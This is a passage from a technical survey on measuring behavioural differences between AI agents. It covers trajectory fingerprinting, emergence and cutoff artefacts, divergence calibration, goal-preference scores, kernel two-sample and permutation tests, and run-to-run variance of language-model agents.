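Another test for persistent differences is whether a classifier can identify an agent from its run on a task the classifier hasn't seen. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) converts agents' logs into sequences of actions such as searching, reading a file, editing and running a test. An algorithm then repeatedly merges actions that often occur together, until it has a vocabulary of 192 longer procedures.

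A classifier trained on these patterns identified the agent in 85.7% of runs, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy changed by only 0.7 percentage points when no task appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier wasn't just recognising tasks, as a board game classifier can do by recognising the seed.

The fingerprints belong to a model and its harness together. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each ran in a harness that no other model used, so the classifier could identify them from the harness alone. Among the agents in a common harness, SWE-agent, it often confused GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus. Oderinwale also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between agents' patterns:

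| Agents compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| A model and a smaller one trained on its runs | 0.250 |
| Different generations of one model family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

By this measure, a change of harness altered behaviour about as much as a change of model generation. However, Claude 3.5 was the only model tested in two harnesses, and one of them, Agentless, follows the same 13 steps every time. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a smaller effect with two more flexible harnesses. A model wrote more bug-reproduction scripts in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands, but it made a similar number of checks in both (18.2 and 20.0 per run). The amount of checking may persist across harnesses better than the form it takes.

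Oderinwale's labels come directly from the logged commands, which avoids relying on an unreliable annotator, but the set of labels is narrower and applies only to programming. All the tasks were software repairs, so the fingerprints show only that habits persist from one repair to the next. Of these studies, only A-B-D tests whether differences persist across types of work.

### From software tasks to games

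None of A-B-D's 12 task types is a game. Just over half of its trajectories (14,296 of 27,803) come from two collections of runs on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a narrow range of text-based tasks, as with Agent Behavior Maps.

The features are an even greater obstacle. Most of the 79 that passed came from wording, and a chess program produces no text. The planning labels also depend on what an agent writes, so a program that examines thousands of positions before each move would score zero for planning. The adjustment and the filters would work with other features, such as action entropy or the share of risky moves, but finding out which of these features reveal traits would require new recordings.

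*M3-BENCH* (2026) has a suitable design for such a test. Language-model agents and 50 people play the same 24 games, in which players have partly shared and partly conflicting interests. The benchmark combines each player's behaviour into an overall profile, but this can be calculated even if the player behaves inconsistently, so researchers would still need to correlate players' behaviour between games.

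Styles found in a single game are harder to test across tasks. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) divides models that play the board game Ludo into "finishers" and "builders". After rolling a six, Claude 3.5 Haiku advanced a piece already on the board 95% of the time, whereas DeepSeek-Chat brought out new pieces 88% of the time. To test whether these styles are traits, researchers would first have to define what counts as building in another game, such as poker or chess.

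A difference may also not hold for more capable agents in the same game. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) compared DeepSeek and GPT models in a simulated supply chain. The two families differed significantly in 9 of 12 conditions, and DeepSeek models generally made steadier decisions. However, the most capable agents from each family did not differ significantly.

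## Measuring differences by degree instead of by category

Calling a Ludo agent a "finisher" turns a rate, such as advancing a piece 95% of the time, into a category. This requires a cutoff, which can hide a steady change in the rate or make it look sudden.

### A steady change and a cutoff

Suppose an agent makes ten similar decisions per episode and becomes more cautious during training. A researcher saves six versions and calls a version "cautious" if it chooses the cautious action more than 75% of the time.

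| Chance of the cautious action at each decision | Average cautious moves per episode | Label | Episodes with ten cautious moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | Bold | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | Bold | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | Bold | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | Cautious | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | Cautious | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 10 | Cautious | 100% |

The average rises by one move from each version to the next. The label hides most of this change and makes it look as if something special happened between 0.7 and 0.8. The last column has a similar problem because it counts only fully cautious episodes, so nine cautious moves out of ten count the same as none. Its values barely change at first and then rise steeply. In a test of 100 episodes, the version at 0.6 would have about a 55% chance of producing no fully cautious episode, so it could look incapable of producing one.

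*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a pass rate as the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a cutoff τ. This probability can change sharply while the distribution of Z changes smoothly. Pooling easy and hard cases can also create an apparent threshold.

Single actions can also be scored as all-or-nothing. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) asked language models to watch a hidden program play a game and write a program that acts the same way. If the hidden program bets 100 chips in poker, a bet of 90 is nearly right and a fold is not, but an exact-match score counts both as wrong. *RevengeBench* therefore measured the distance between the two programs' actions on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the states in new recordings of the hidden program.

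Across 75 hidden programs in five games, the twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance between a simple starter program and the hidden one. That percentage is defined the same way in every game, but Rahmani and colleagues had to design a separate action distance for each. They left out a sixth game, CoreWar, because its actions didn't allow such a comparison.

### The debate over emergent abilities

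The best-known argument about cutoffs concerns what language models can do rather than how they act. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability came from how the models were scored.

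Schaeffer and colleagues use the same mathematical model as the last column of the table. If a language model gets each token (a word or part of one) right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability of about p^L. When L is large, a steady rise in p therefore looks like a sudden jump in accuracy. They tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

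They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities identified there by hand appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which require either an exact match with the correct answer or the highest probability on the correct option. Finally, they deliberately created an apparent jump in small networks that compress and rebuild images. The networks improved smoothly with size, but the improvement looked abrupt when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

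Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted their training text. On four sets of exam questions and maths problems, models did no better than guessing until their prediction loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the two sets of exam questions, the researchers found the same turning point with continuous scores, such as the probability of the correct answer. But performance climbed gradually after that point, so this is evidence of a change in the rate of improvement rather than a sudden jump.

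The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two further replies. Gu and colleagues found sharp transitions in how models learn facts, even under a continuous loss. Krakauer and colleagues argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent, because emergence in the technical sense requires identifying an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour.

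### Recognising a real switch

The best behavioural evidence of a real switch is two separate clusters of results, with few in between, on a measure that could have shown intermediate values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025; not the team behind A-B-D) trained the same model many times with different random seeds to look for such clusters.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small networks of each size on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit additions. At many sizes, some runs solved the longer additions and others failed, with few in between. The results still formed two clusters when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous error based on the worst-predicted token in each answer. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.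 A researcher who trained only one network of each size would have seen a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck.

They found the same pattern in 80 copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They randomised each copy's final layers, then trained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. Hartigan's dip test confirmed the clusters at 10% on a continuous loss (p < 0.001). The test measures how far a set of results departs from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution.

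Averages can hide clusters. In a grammar test by Zhao and colleagues, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Either pattern could produce an average of 70%.

Two other papers look for switches more directly. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts statistical methods from physics to detect transitions in a model's outputs, so researchers don't have to choose in advance which quantity to watch. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden improvements during training to when a model learns particular attention patterns, which control what earlier text it draws on. This link provides part of the internal explanation that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

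Researchers can also look for clusters among a single agent's episodes. Suppose two agents each choose the cautious action half the time over episodes of ten decisions. The first chooses at random at every decision, while the second chooses at random once, at the start, and repeats that choice throughout the episode. Both average five cautious actions per episode. But the first takes exactly five in 25% of its episodes and none or ten in only 0.2%, whereas the second always takes none or ten, so its episodes form two clusters.

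Agents can differ by degree even when their episodes form distinct clusters. Every episode by agent A or B follows one of two routes, and the agents differ only in how often they take each one. To show that agents come in distinct types, researchers need to find clusters across agents, such as runs with different seeds, and rule out clusters created by the method. A score that can only be 0 or 1 can split agents into two groups even when their behaviour varies by degree, and so can a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

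### A calibration series

Researchers can test whether a metric measures how much agents differ by building agents that differ by known amounts, for example by mixing two policies. A 10% mixture of A and B follows B with probability 0.1 and A otherwise, so it takes Top's route with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The table compares a series of such mixtures with A.

| Share of B | Route probabilities | Total variation | KL from A, nats | Jensen–Shannon distance, base 2 |
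|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.0032 | 0.034 |
| 25% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.085 |
| 50% | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.174 |
| 75% | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.193 | 0.270 |
| 100% | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0.383 |

From pure B to the 10% mixture, total variation falls by a factor of 10, from 0.40 to 0.04, while KL falls by a factor of 115, from 0.368 to 0.0032.

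KL falls faster than total variation because it averages log ratios that can be positive or negative. Each choice of Top's route is evidence for the mixture, and each choice of Left's is evidence for A. When the agents are nearly alike, the positive and negative log ratios almost cancel out. Total variation adds up absolute differences, which can't cancel.

*On f-Divergences* (2018) gives an exact result for a related measure, the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared relative differences in probability. For a mixture with a share λ of B, this divergence is exactly λ² times its value for pure B. KL is about half the chi-squared divergence when λ is small. Here the chi-squared divergence of B from A is 0.64, so KL for the 10% mixture should be about ½ × 0.64 × 0.1² = 0.0032, which matches the table. Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of a divergence that also shrinks with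 λ², so it falls roughly in proportion to λ.

KL doesn't always shrink this fast. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) compares a policy that always takes the action it rates best with one that chooses at random a fraction ε of the time. With n possible actions, the KL divergence between them, averaged over the first policy's actions, is −log(1 − ε + ε/n). For four actions, this is 0.0075 nats at ε = 0.01 and 0.078 at ε = 0.1, so it grows almost in proportion to ε. The first policy never takes the other actions, so there are no negative terms to cancel the positive one. The paper adjusts another kind of noise until it changes the policy by the amount this formula gives.

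Mixing the policies by episode is safer for calibration than mixing them by decision. The two methods give the same result in the grid, where A and B make only one random choice, but they can differ elsewhere. If two agents circle the edge in opposite directions, a mixture that picks one of them for each episode circles one way or the other. A mixture that picks again at every step shuffles back and forth, which neither agent does. Mixing by episode also makes the total variation between whole-trajectory distributions exactly proportional to λ.

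A useful metric should put the mixtures in the right order and give distances that grow at a known rate. The smallest difference from A that it can detect also depends on the number of episodes. A calibration series is a stricter test than the ones Kanervisto and colleagues used, because it provides a known behavioural difference to measure against. The TORCS drivers come closer to such a series, since the order of their speeds and noise levels is known, but nobody can say in advance how much one step in speed should add to the distance.

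### How small changes build up

A small difference at each decision can produce a large difference over an episode. Suppose one agent always follows a safe path, while another has a 1% chance of stepping off it at each move and can't return. The total variation distance between their action distributions on the path is 0.01 at each move, but after 100 moves the second agent has left the path in about 63% of episodes (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

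The p^L formula applies here too, but here the steep change is real because a single mistake has permanent effects. If the agent could return to the path on its next move, it would be off the path only about 1% of the time. The share of episodes with at least one mistake would still be 63%, but it would exaggerate the difference in where the agents spend their time. Reporting both the rate per decision and the result per episode lets readers tell these cases apart.

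Small differences also become easier to detect when agents repeat a choice. If A and the 10% mixture each made their choice 100 times per episode, independently each time, the KL divergence would add up to 0.32 nats, and the total variation between their sequences of choices would be about 0.31.

### From goal labels to preferences

Research on the goals that agents learn has often sorted those goals into categories. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues in which agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, the agents generally went for the gem. The natural conclusion was that they had learned to pursue a colour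 rather than a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment in simpler mazes with 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 mazes and recorded how often it reached one object before the other. They treated 80%, not 100%, as a full preference, because an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object on the way about 20% of the time.

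Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference while still navigating well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, probably because yellow appears in both the red and green channels of a screen image and agents differed in which channel they used to find the goal. A label such as "pursues colour" would have hidden both the agents without a preference and the effect of the seed.

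### Preference scores for 276 pairs of objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured preferences across many more objects and training histories. Their agents moved through random eight-by-eight mazes, seeing only an image of the maze. They gained 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move, with a limit of 200 moves. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible goals.

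The researchers trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red and black goals. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Adding versions with a second, unrewarded object in the maze brought the total to 298.

They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. They then summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, a system best known from chess rankings. The probability of choosing object X over object Y is

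P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_X − V_Y)/400)),

where V is an object's score. A gap of 200 points means the agent chooses the higher-scoring object 76% of the time.

One score per object can describe all 276 comparisons only if the agent's preferences are consistent. For example, if it chooses a cross over a ring three times as often as the reverse, and a ring over a plus three times as often as the reverse, it must choose the cross over the plus nine times as often as the reverse. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents received a reward for only one object at a time.

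Brown and Young tested this by fitting the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and predicting the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. This figure measures categories, because a prediction of 51% counts as correct even if the agent chose that object 95% of the time. The average error in the predicted probability, about 9 percentage points, is more informative about degree. Some of that error is noise, since a rate based on 100 episodes can easily be off by 4 or 5 points.

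On the Elo scale, A's even choice is a gap of 0 points, the 10% mixture's choice is a gap of 28, and B's is a gap of 382. Raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% adds another 400 points, although this is a small change and 100 episodes would rarely be enough to distinguish the two. Large Elo gaps are therefore much less certain than small ones.

### How early goals persist

Averaging the scores of all objects with a given colour or shape shows how much an agent values that feature. Shape generally had more influence than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

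Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross valued crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the agents trained in two stages. Labelling these agents by their latest goal would have hidden their earlier preferences.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature became stronger and its preference for the new one developed less. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent that trained only on a red cross. The order of the stages mattered in such cases, but had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

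### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers. These determine the value of each colour and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. The predicted chance of reaching a lone object is e^v/(1 + e^v). The method simulates training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers to raise the chance of reaching the current goal, with a term that discourages complete certainty. If the simulation runs long enough, it settles when the goal's value reaches a fixed target, about 1.4 for these agents.

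A simplified version, in which all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn, explains most of the findings:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

After training on the red diamond, red is already worth 0.70, so a red cross is halfway to the target value. The second stage adds only the missing 0.70, split equally between red and cross. The value of red therefore rises, the value of diamond stays the same, and cross gains half as much as it would have without the earlier training. If the goals shared no feature, the training order would not matter.

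The full method also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable parameters, which are the same for all 298 agents. The table gives the average KL divergence (lower is better) between observed and predicted choices, including the choice of neither object.

| Method | Training histories held out of the fit | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
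|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Ignoring effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using only the last stage gave poor results, which confirms that earlier training matters. The order of the stages matters much less, since ignoring it made almost no difference for held-out histories. The method also predicted the behaviour of two-stage agents reasonably well using data only from one-stage agents.

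When both methods use all the data, latent policy gradients give a divergence of 0.151, compared with 0.092 for fitting a separate score for every object directly to each agent's choices. Latent policy gradients cover about 79% of the distance between the divergence for equal probabilities and the lowest divergence that any such set of scores could achieve.

The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference, so any one agent's scores may partly reflect luck. Patterns that recur across dozens of training histories are more reliable. All the agents also had the same network design, learning algorithm and type of maze, so the greater influence of shape may be specific to that combination.

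Preference scores can work in any environment that lets an agent choose between two things, and a 200-point gap means the same odds of choosing the higher-scored one everywhere. The objects are harder to match across environments, since a preference for red crosses has no counterpart in chess.

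## Testing whether a small difference is real

Every behavioural distance comes from a limited number of episodes, so part of it is due to chance. Suppose agent A, which takes Top's route half the time, plays two sets of 100 episodes. The sets will contain the same number of trips by Top's route only about 6% of the time. On average, the share of trips by that route will differ by 5.6 percentage points between the sets, so a researcher who mistook them for two agents would measure a total variation of about 0.056. That is more than the true distance of 0.04 between A and the 10% mixture of A and B.

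A finer description of behaviour increases the distance that chance alone produces. If an agent chose equally among 100 routes, two sets of 100 episodes from that agent would be about 0.52 apart on average. Repeating the comparison wouldn't bring the average down, because distances can't be negative and so can't cancel out.

A *two-sample test* estimates how easily chance alone could produce the measured distance. Its *null hypothesis* is that both sets of episodes come from the same distribution, and researchers reject it if the distance is larger than chance would usually produce. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, or false alarm, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. The *level* of a test, usually 5%, is the highest false-alarm rate it allows. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size.

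No test can guarantee high power against every possible difference. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that is easy to adapt to agents. Suppose an agent stores 10,000 varied episodes by another agent and replays one at random each time. Over 100 episodes, the chance of no repeats is about 61% (the paper's own figure is slightly higher). If there are no repeats, the record is indistinguishable from 100 new episodes by the original agent.

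### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test that Gretton and colleagues developed uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the quantity that AutoQD's distance approximates. They define it as the largest gap between the two samples' average values on any function from a chosen set of smooth functions. For a suitable set, the definition reduces to three average similarities:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

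Here x and x′ are independent episodes by one agent, y and y′ are independent episodes by the other, and the *kernel* k measures how similar two episodes are. The first two terms are the similarities within each agent, and the last is the similarity between the two agents.

For the grid, k could be 1 if two episodes follow the same route and 0 otherwise. Two episodes by A match 50% of the time, two by B match 82% of the time, and an episode by A matches one by B 50% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32, and MMD is 0.566. The MMD between A and the 10% mixture is a tenth as large.

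Subtracting the within-agent averages also solves the earlier problem with edit distance, where two episodes by A were as far apart on average as one by A and one by B. Twice the average distance between the agents, minus the average distance within each agent, is 2 × 4 − 4 − 1.44 = 2.56. The result would be zero for two identical agents.

For continuous data, such as positions, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. If σ is close to zero, the kernel treats all distinct points as dissimilar, and if σ is very large, it treats all points as alike. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compares six widths in a related test. The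 median was broadly as good as the best fixed width, while the narrowest and widest had noticeably less power.

The kernel sets the scale of an MMD, so a value of 0.1 has no fixed meaning. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that values from different kernels aren't comparable, and instead compares kernels by the power of the tests they produce.

### A permutation test

A permutation test works out how large the distance would be if the agents' names meant nothing. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which applies MMD to the question of whether machine-generated works are distinctive in copyright law, sets out the procedure. For two agents, it is:

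1. Measure the distance between the two agents' episodes.
2. Put all the episodes into one pool.
3. Shuffle the pool and deal it into two groups of the original sizes.
4. Measure the distance between these groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 2,000.
6. Count the shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

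The result is the *p-value*. At the 5% level, a researcher rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The added 1 counts the original grouping, which is one of the possible shuffles, and keeps the p-value above zero.

With only a few episodes, we can check every possible grouping instead of shuffling at random. Suppose one agent's four episodes last 10, 11, 12 and 13 moves, and another's last 14, 15, 16 and 17. The averages differ by 4. There are 70 ways to divide eight episodes into two groups of four, and only the original grouping and the same grouping with the agents swapped produce a gap that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With three episodes each, there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value could never be below 0.10, however different the agents were.

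The test works because episodes are *exchangeable* under the null hypothesis, meaning that every assignment of names to episodes is equally likely. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) notes that the limit on false alarms therefore holds at any sample size. It also holds for any distance, so researchers can use the same procedure with JSON-Bag prototypes or playstyle distances, provided they rebuild the prototypes after every shuffle.

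A p-value of 0.03 means that if the agents were the same, a distance at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. It is not the probability that the agents are the same.

### A test for movement in games

Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, adapted this approach to compare how game characters move. They record a character's position at every time step and cut random snippets of 4 to 32 steps from each episode. They subtract the starting position from each snippet so that it describes a movement rather than a place. They take the same number of snippets from every episode so that long episodes don't dominate.

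An ordinary permutation test was too sensitive for their purpose. With so many snippets, its p-value was almost always close to zero, so it couldn't rank agents by similarity to a human. They replaced it with a test whose sensitivity they could adjust:

1. Draw m snippets from each agent with replacement, measure the MMD, and repeat 1,000 times.
2. Take the α-quantile of these distances. For α = 0.10, this is the value that 10% of them fall below.
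3. Pool the snippets, draw two groups of m from the pool, measure the MMD, and again repeat 1,000 times.
4. Report the share of the pooled distances that exceed the value from step 2.

Colbert and Saeedi calibrated the test on two 128-dimensional normal distributions, shifting the mean of one in steps of 0.02. The table gives the median result of ten repetitions with m = 100.

| Shift | α = 0.10 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.50 |
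|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 71.3% | 46.7% |
| 0.02 | 85.9% | 64.8% | 41.0% |
| 0.04 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 24.9% |
| 0.06 | 48.6% | 24.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.08 | 18.4% | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.10 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The result falls steadily as the shift grows, so it can rank agents. It doesn't behave like an ordinary p-value, although Colbert and Saeedi call it a p-value. If two agents are identical, an ordinary p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is below 0.05 in 5% of tests. Theirs tends to 1 − α, because the separate and pooled distances then have the same distribution, and a share 1 − α of any distribution lies above its α-quantile. A cutoff of 0.05 therefore doesn't give a false-alarm rate of 5%. A value of about 47% means the distributions are identical if α is 0.50, but 0.06 apart if α is 0.10.

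The result also depends on m, the number of snippets in each draw. Suppose behaviour is a single normally distributed quantity, two agents' averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations, and α is 0.50. If the distance is the gap between the averages and there are many recordings, the result is about 0.39 with m = 25, 0.16 with m = 100, and less than 0.0001 with m = 1,000. Colbert and Saeedi used 100 draws for the calibration, 1,000 for their own game and 250 for another team's data, so their percentages aren't comparable across the three experiments.

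The kernel formula in the paper is also wrong. It reads k(x, y) = −exp(‖x − y‖²)/2σ², with both the minus sign and the division outside the exponential. This would make a point's similarity to itself negative, which a valid kernel doesn't allow. The width σ would only rescale every value, so the choice of σ would make no difference. In the calibration, a typical squared distance between two points is 256, and exp(256) is about 10¹¹¹, so the most distant pairs would outweigh all the others. The smooth results in the table suggest that the formula is a misprint and that the software used the standard Gaussian kernel.

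### Players, a learned agent and a scripted one

In Colbert and Saeedi's own game, characters collected tokens in a maze while avoiding enemies. An agent trained with PPO, a scripted agent and two people each played the same 40 mazes. The scripted agent knew where every token was and followed a built-in map of the walkable areas.

With α = 0.10, the two people scored 69% to 79% against each other, depending on the length of the snippets. The PPO agent scored 74% to 78% against the two people combined, and the scripted agent scored 0.0% at every setting. The test clearly separates the scripted agent from the people, but a score of zero doesn't show how large the difference is.

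The PPO agent's high score is harder to interpret. The agent was sometimes closer to the two players than they were to each other, but the comparisons aren't equivalent. The agent was compared with the players' combined data, so an agent whose movements fell between theirs would be closer to that data than either player was to the other. The PPO agent also took about 288 steps per section of maze, compared with 190 and 222 for the players. Even the longest snippets lasted only 32 steps, too small a part of a section to judge whether an agent chose sensible routes.

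Colbert and Saeedi then applied the test to recordings from the Navigation Turing Test, in which 60 people had judged one of two learned agents more human-like 78% of the time. The test also ranked that agent higher, by 19.6% to 8.6% with the shortest snippets and α = 0.10, and the order was the same at all 12 settings. This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only one pair of agents, a random ranking would have had a 50% chance of agreeing with the judges, and the 12 settings are not independent because they all used the same recordings.

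### How many episodes it takes

Researchers can calculate in advance how many episodes they need. For a behaviour that either happens or doesn't happen in each episode, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ for the two agents, the standard approximation for the number of episodes per agent is

n = (1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The constant 1.96 sets a two-sided level of 5%, which allows for a difference in either direction, and 0.84 sets a power of 80%.

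| Probabilities | Example | Episodes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | A and B | 20 |
| 50% and 60% | A and a 25% mixture | 388 |
| 50% and 55% | A and a 12.5% mixture | 1,565 |
| 50% and 54% | A and a 10% mixture | 2,448 |

Halving the gap between two agents roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed to detect it. With 100 episodes per agent, a researcher would have about a 29% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 60%.

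The formula applies to one behaviour chosen in advance. A test on a detailed description, such as cell visits, may need more episodes. The simplest way to find out how many is to simulate the whole test on a calibration series.

### Time steps, episodes and training runs

The calculation assumes that observations are independent, but successive time steps rarely are. One agent in the previous section chose at random at the start of each episode whether to be cautious, then repeated that choice for all ten decisions. Its ten decisions in an episode therefore contain no more information than one. If a researcher compared two large samples from this agent and treated every decision as independent, they would find a significant difference about 54% of the time.

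Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, explain that shuffling individual time points destroys the dependence between them, which leads to too many false alarms. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) found that the false-alarm rate of a related permutation test rose far above its intended 5% as the series became more dependent. Chwialkowski and colleagues instead multiply the terms of the test statistic by random weights that change gradually over time, which preserves the dependence. This method suits a single long recording, but if the data is divided into episodes, it is easier to shuffle whole episodes.

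Partial dependence between choices also increases the number of episodes needed. Suppose A and the 10% mixture each make their choice 100 times per episode. If the choices were independent, 25 episodes per agent would provide the 2,448 choices needed. If choices within an episode had a correlation of 0.1, each set of 100 would provide about as much information as nine independent choices, so each agent would need 267 episodes.

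Colbert and Saeedi's snippets overlap and come from relatively few episodes. One player's longest episode lasted about 10,900 steps, so the method took that many snippets from each of the player's 40 episodes, or about 436,000 in all. Resampling them shows how much the result depends on which snippets the computer draws, but not how much it would change with 40 new mazes, let alone two new players.

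The right unit also depends on the claim. A researcher needs many episodes by each agent to show that two trained agents differ, but many training runs to show that two training methods produce different behaviour. Each run is only one example of what its method produces, however many episodes the resulting agent plays. Patterson and colleagues compare this to research on rats, where nobody would describe a subspecies after watching one animal. With three runs per method, a permutation test can't produce a p-value below 0.10, but with five it can reach 2/252, or about 0.008.

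Using only a few runs can also miss rare behaviour. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on a small task called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of runs performed very badly. Ten runs have about a 60% chance of including none of these, in which case the algorithm looks better and more consistent than it is. About 30 runs were enough to estimate its average performance accurately.

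A confidence interval describes uncertainty about an average and shrinks towards zero width as runs accumulate. A tolerance interval describes the range that covers, for example, 90% of the agents a method produces, and it stays wide if those agents vary. A behavioural study of a training method usually needs both, because an average can hide separate groups of bold and timid agents.

### Variation between runs of language-model agents

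Language-model agents vary between runs even when nothing about them has changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation over 60,000 attempts at software repairs. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the same 500 tasks.

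At temperature 0, a model is set to always choose the most probable token, but its output can still vary between runs because rounding errors and the way servers group requests introduce small differences in its calculations. Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in different runs at temperature 0. The variation was as large as at the normal setting, and sometimes larger.

Runs also diverged early. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview's runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the normal temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then planned to "search" for a piece of code and looked in a single file. In the second, it planned to "check" the source code and looked through a whole directory. Only the second run solved the task.

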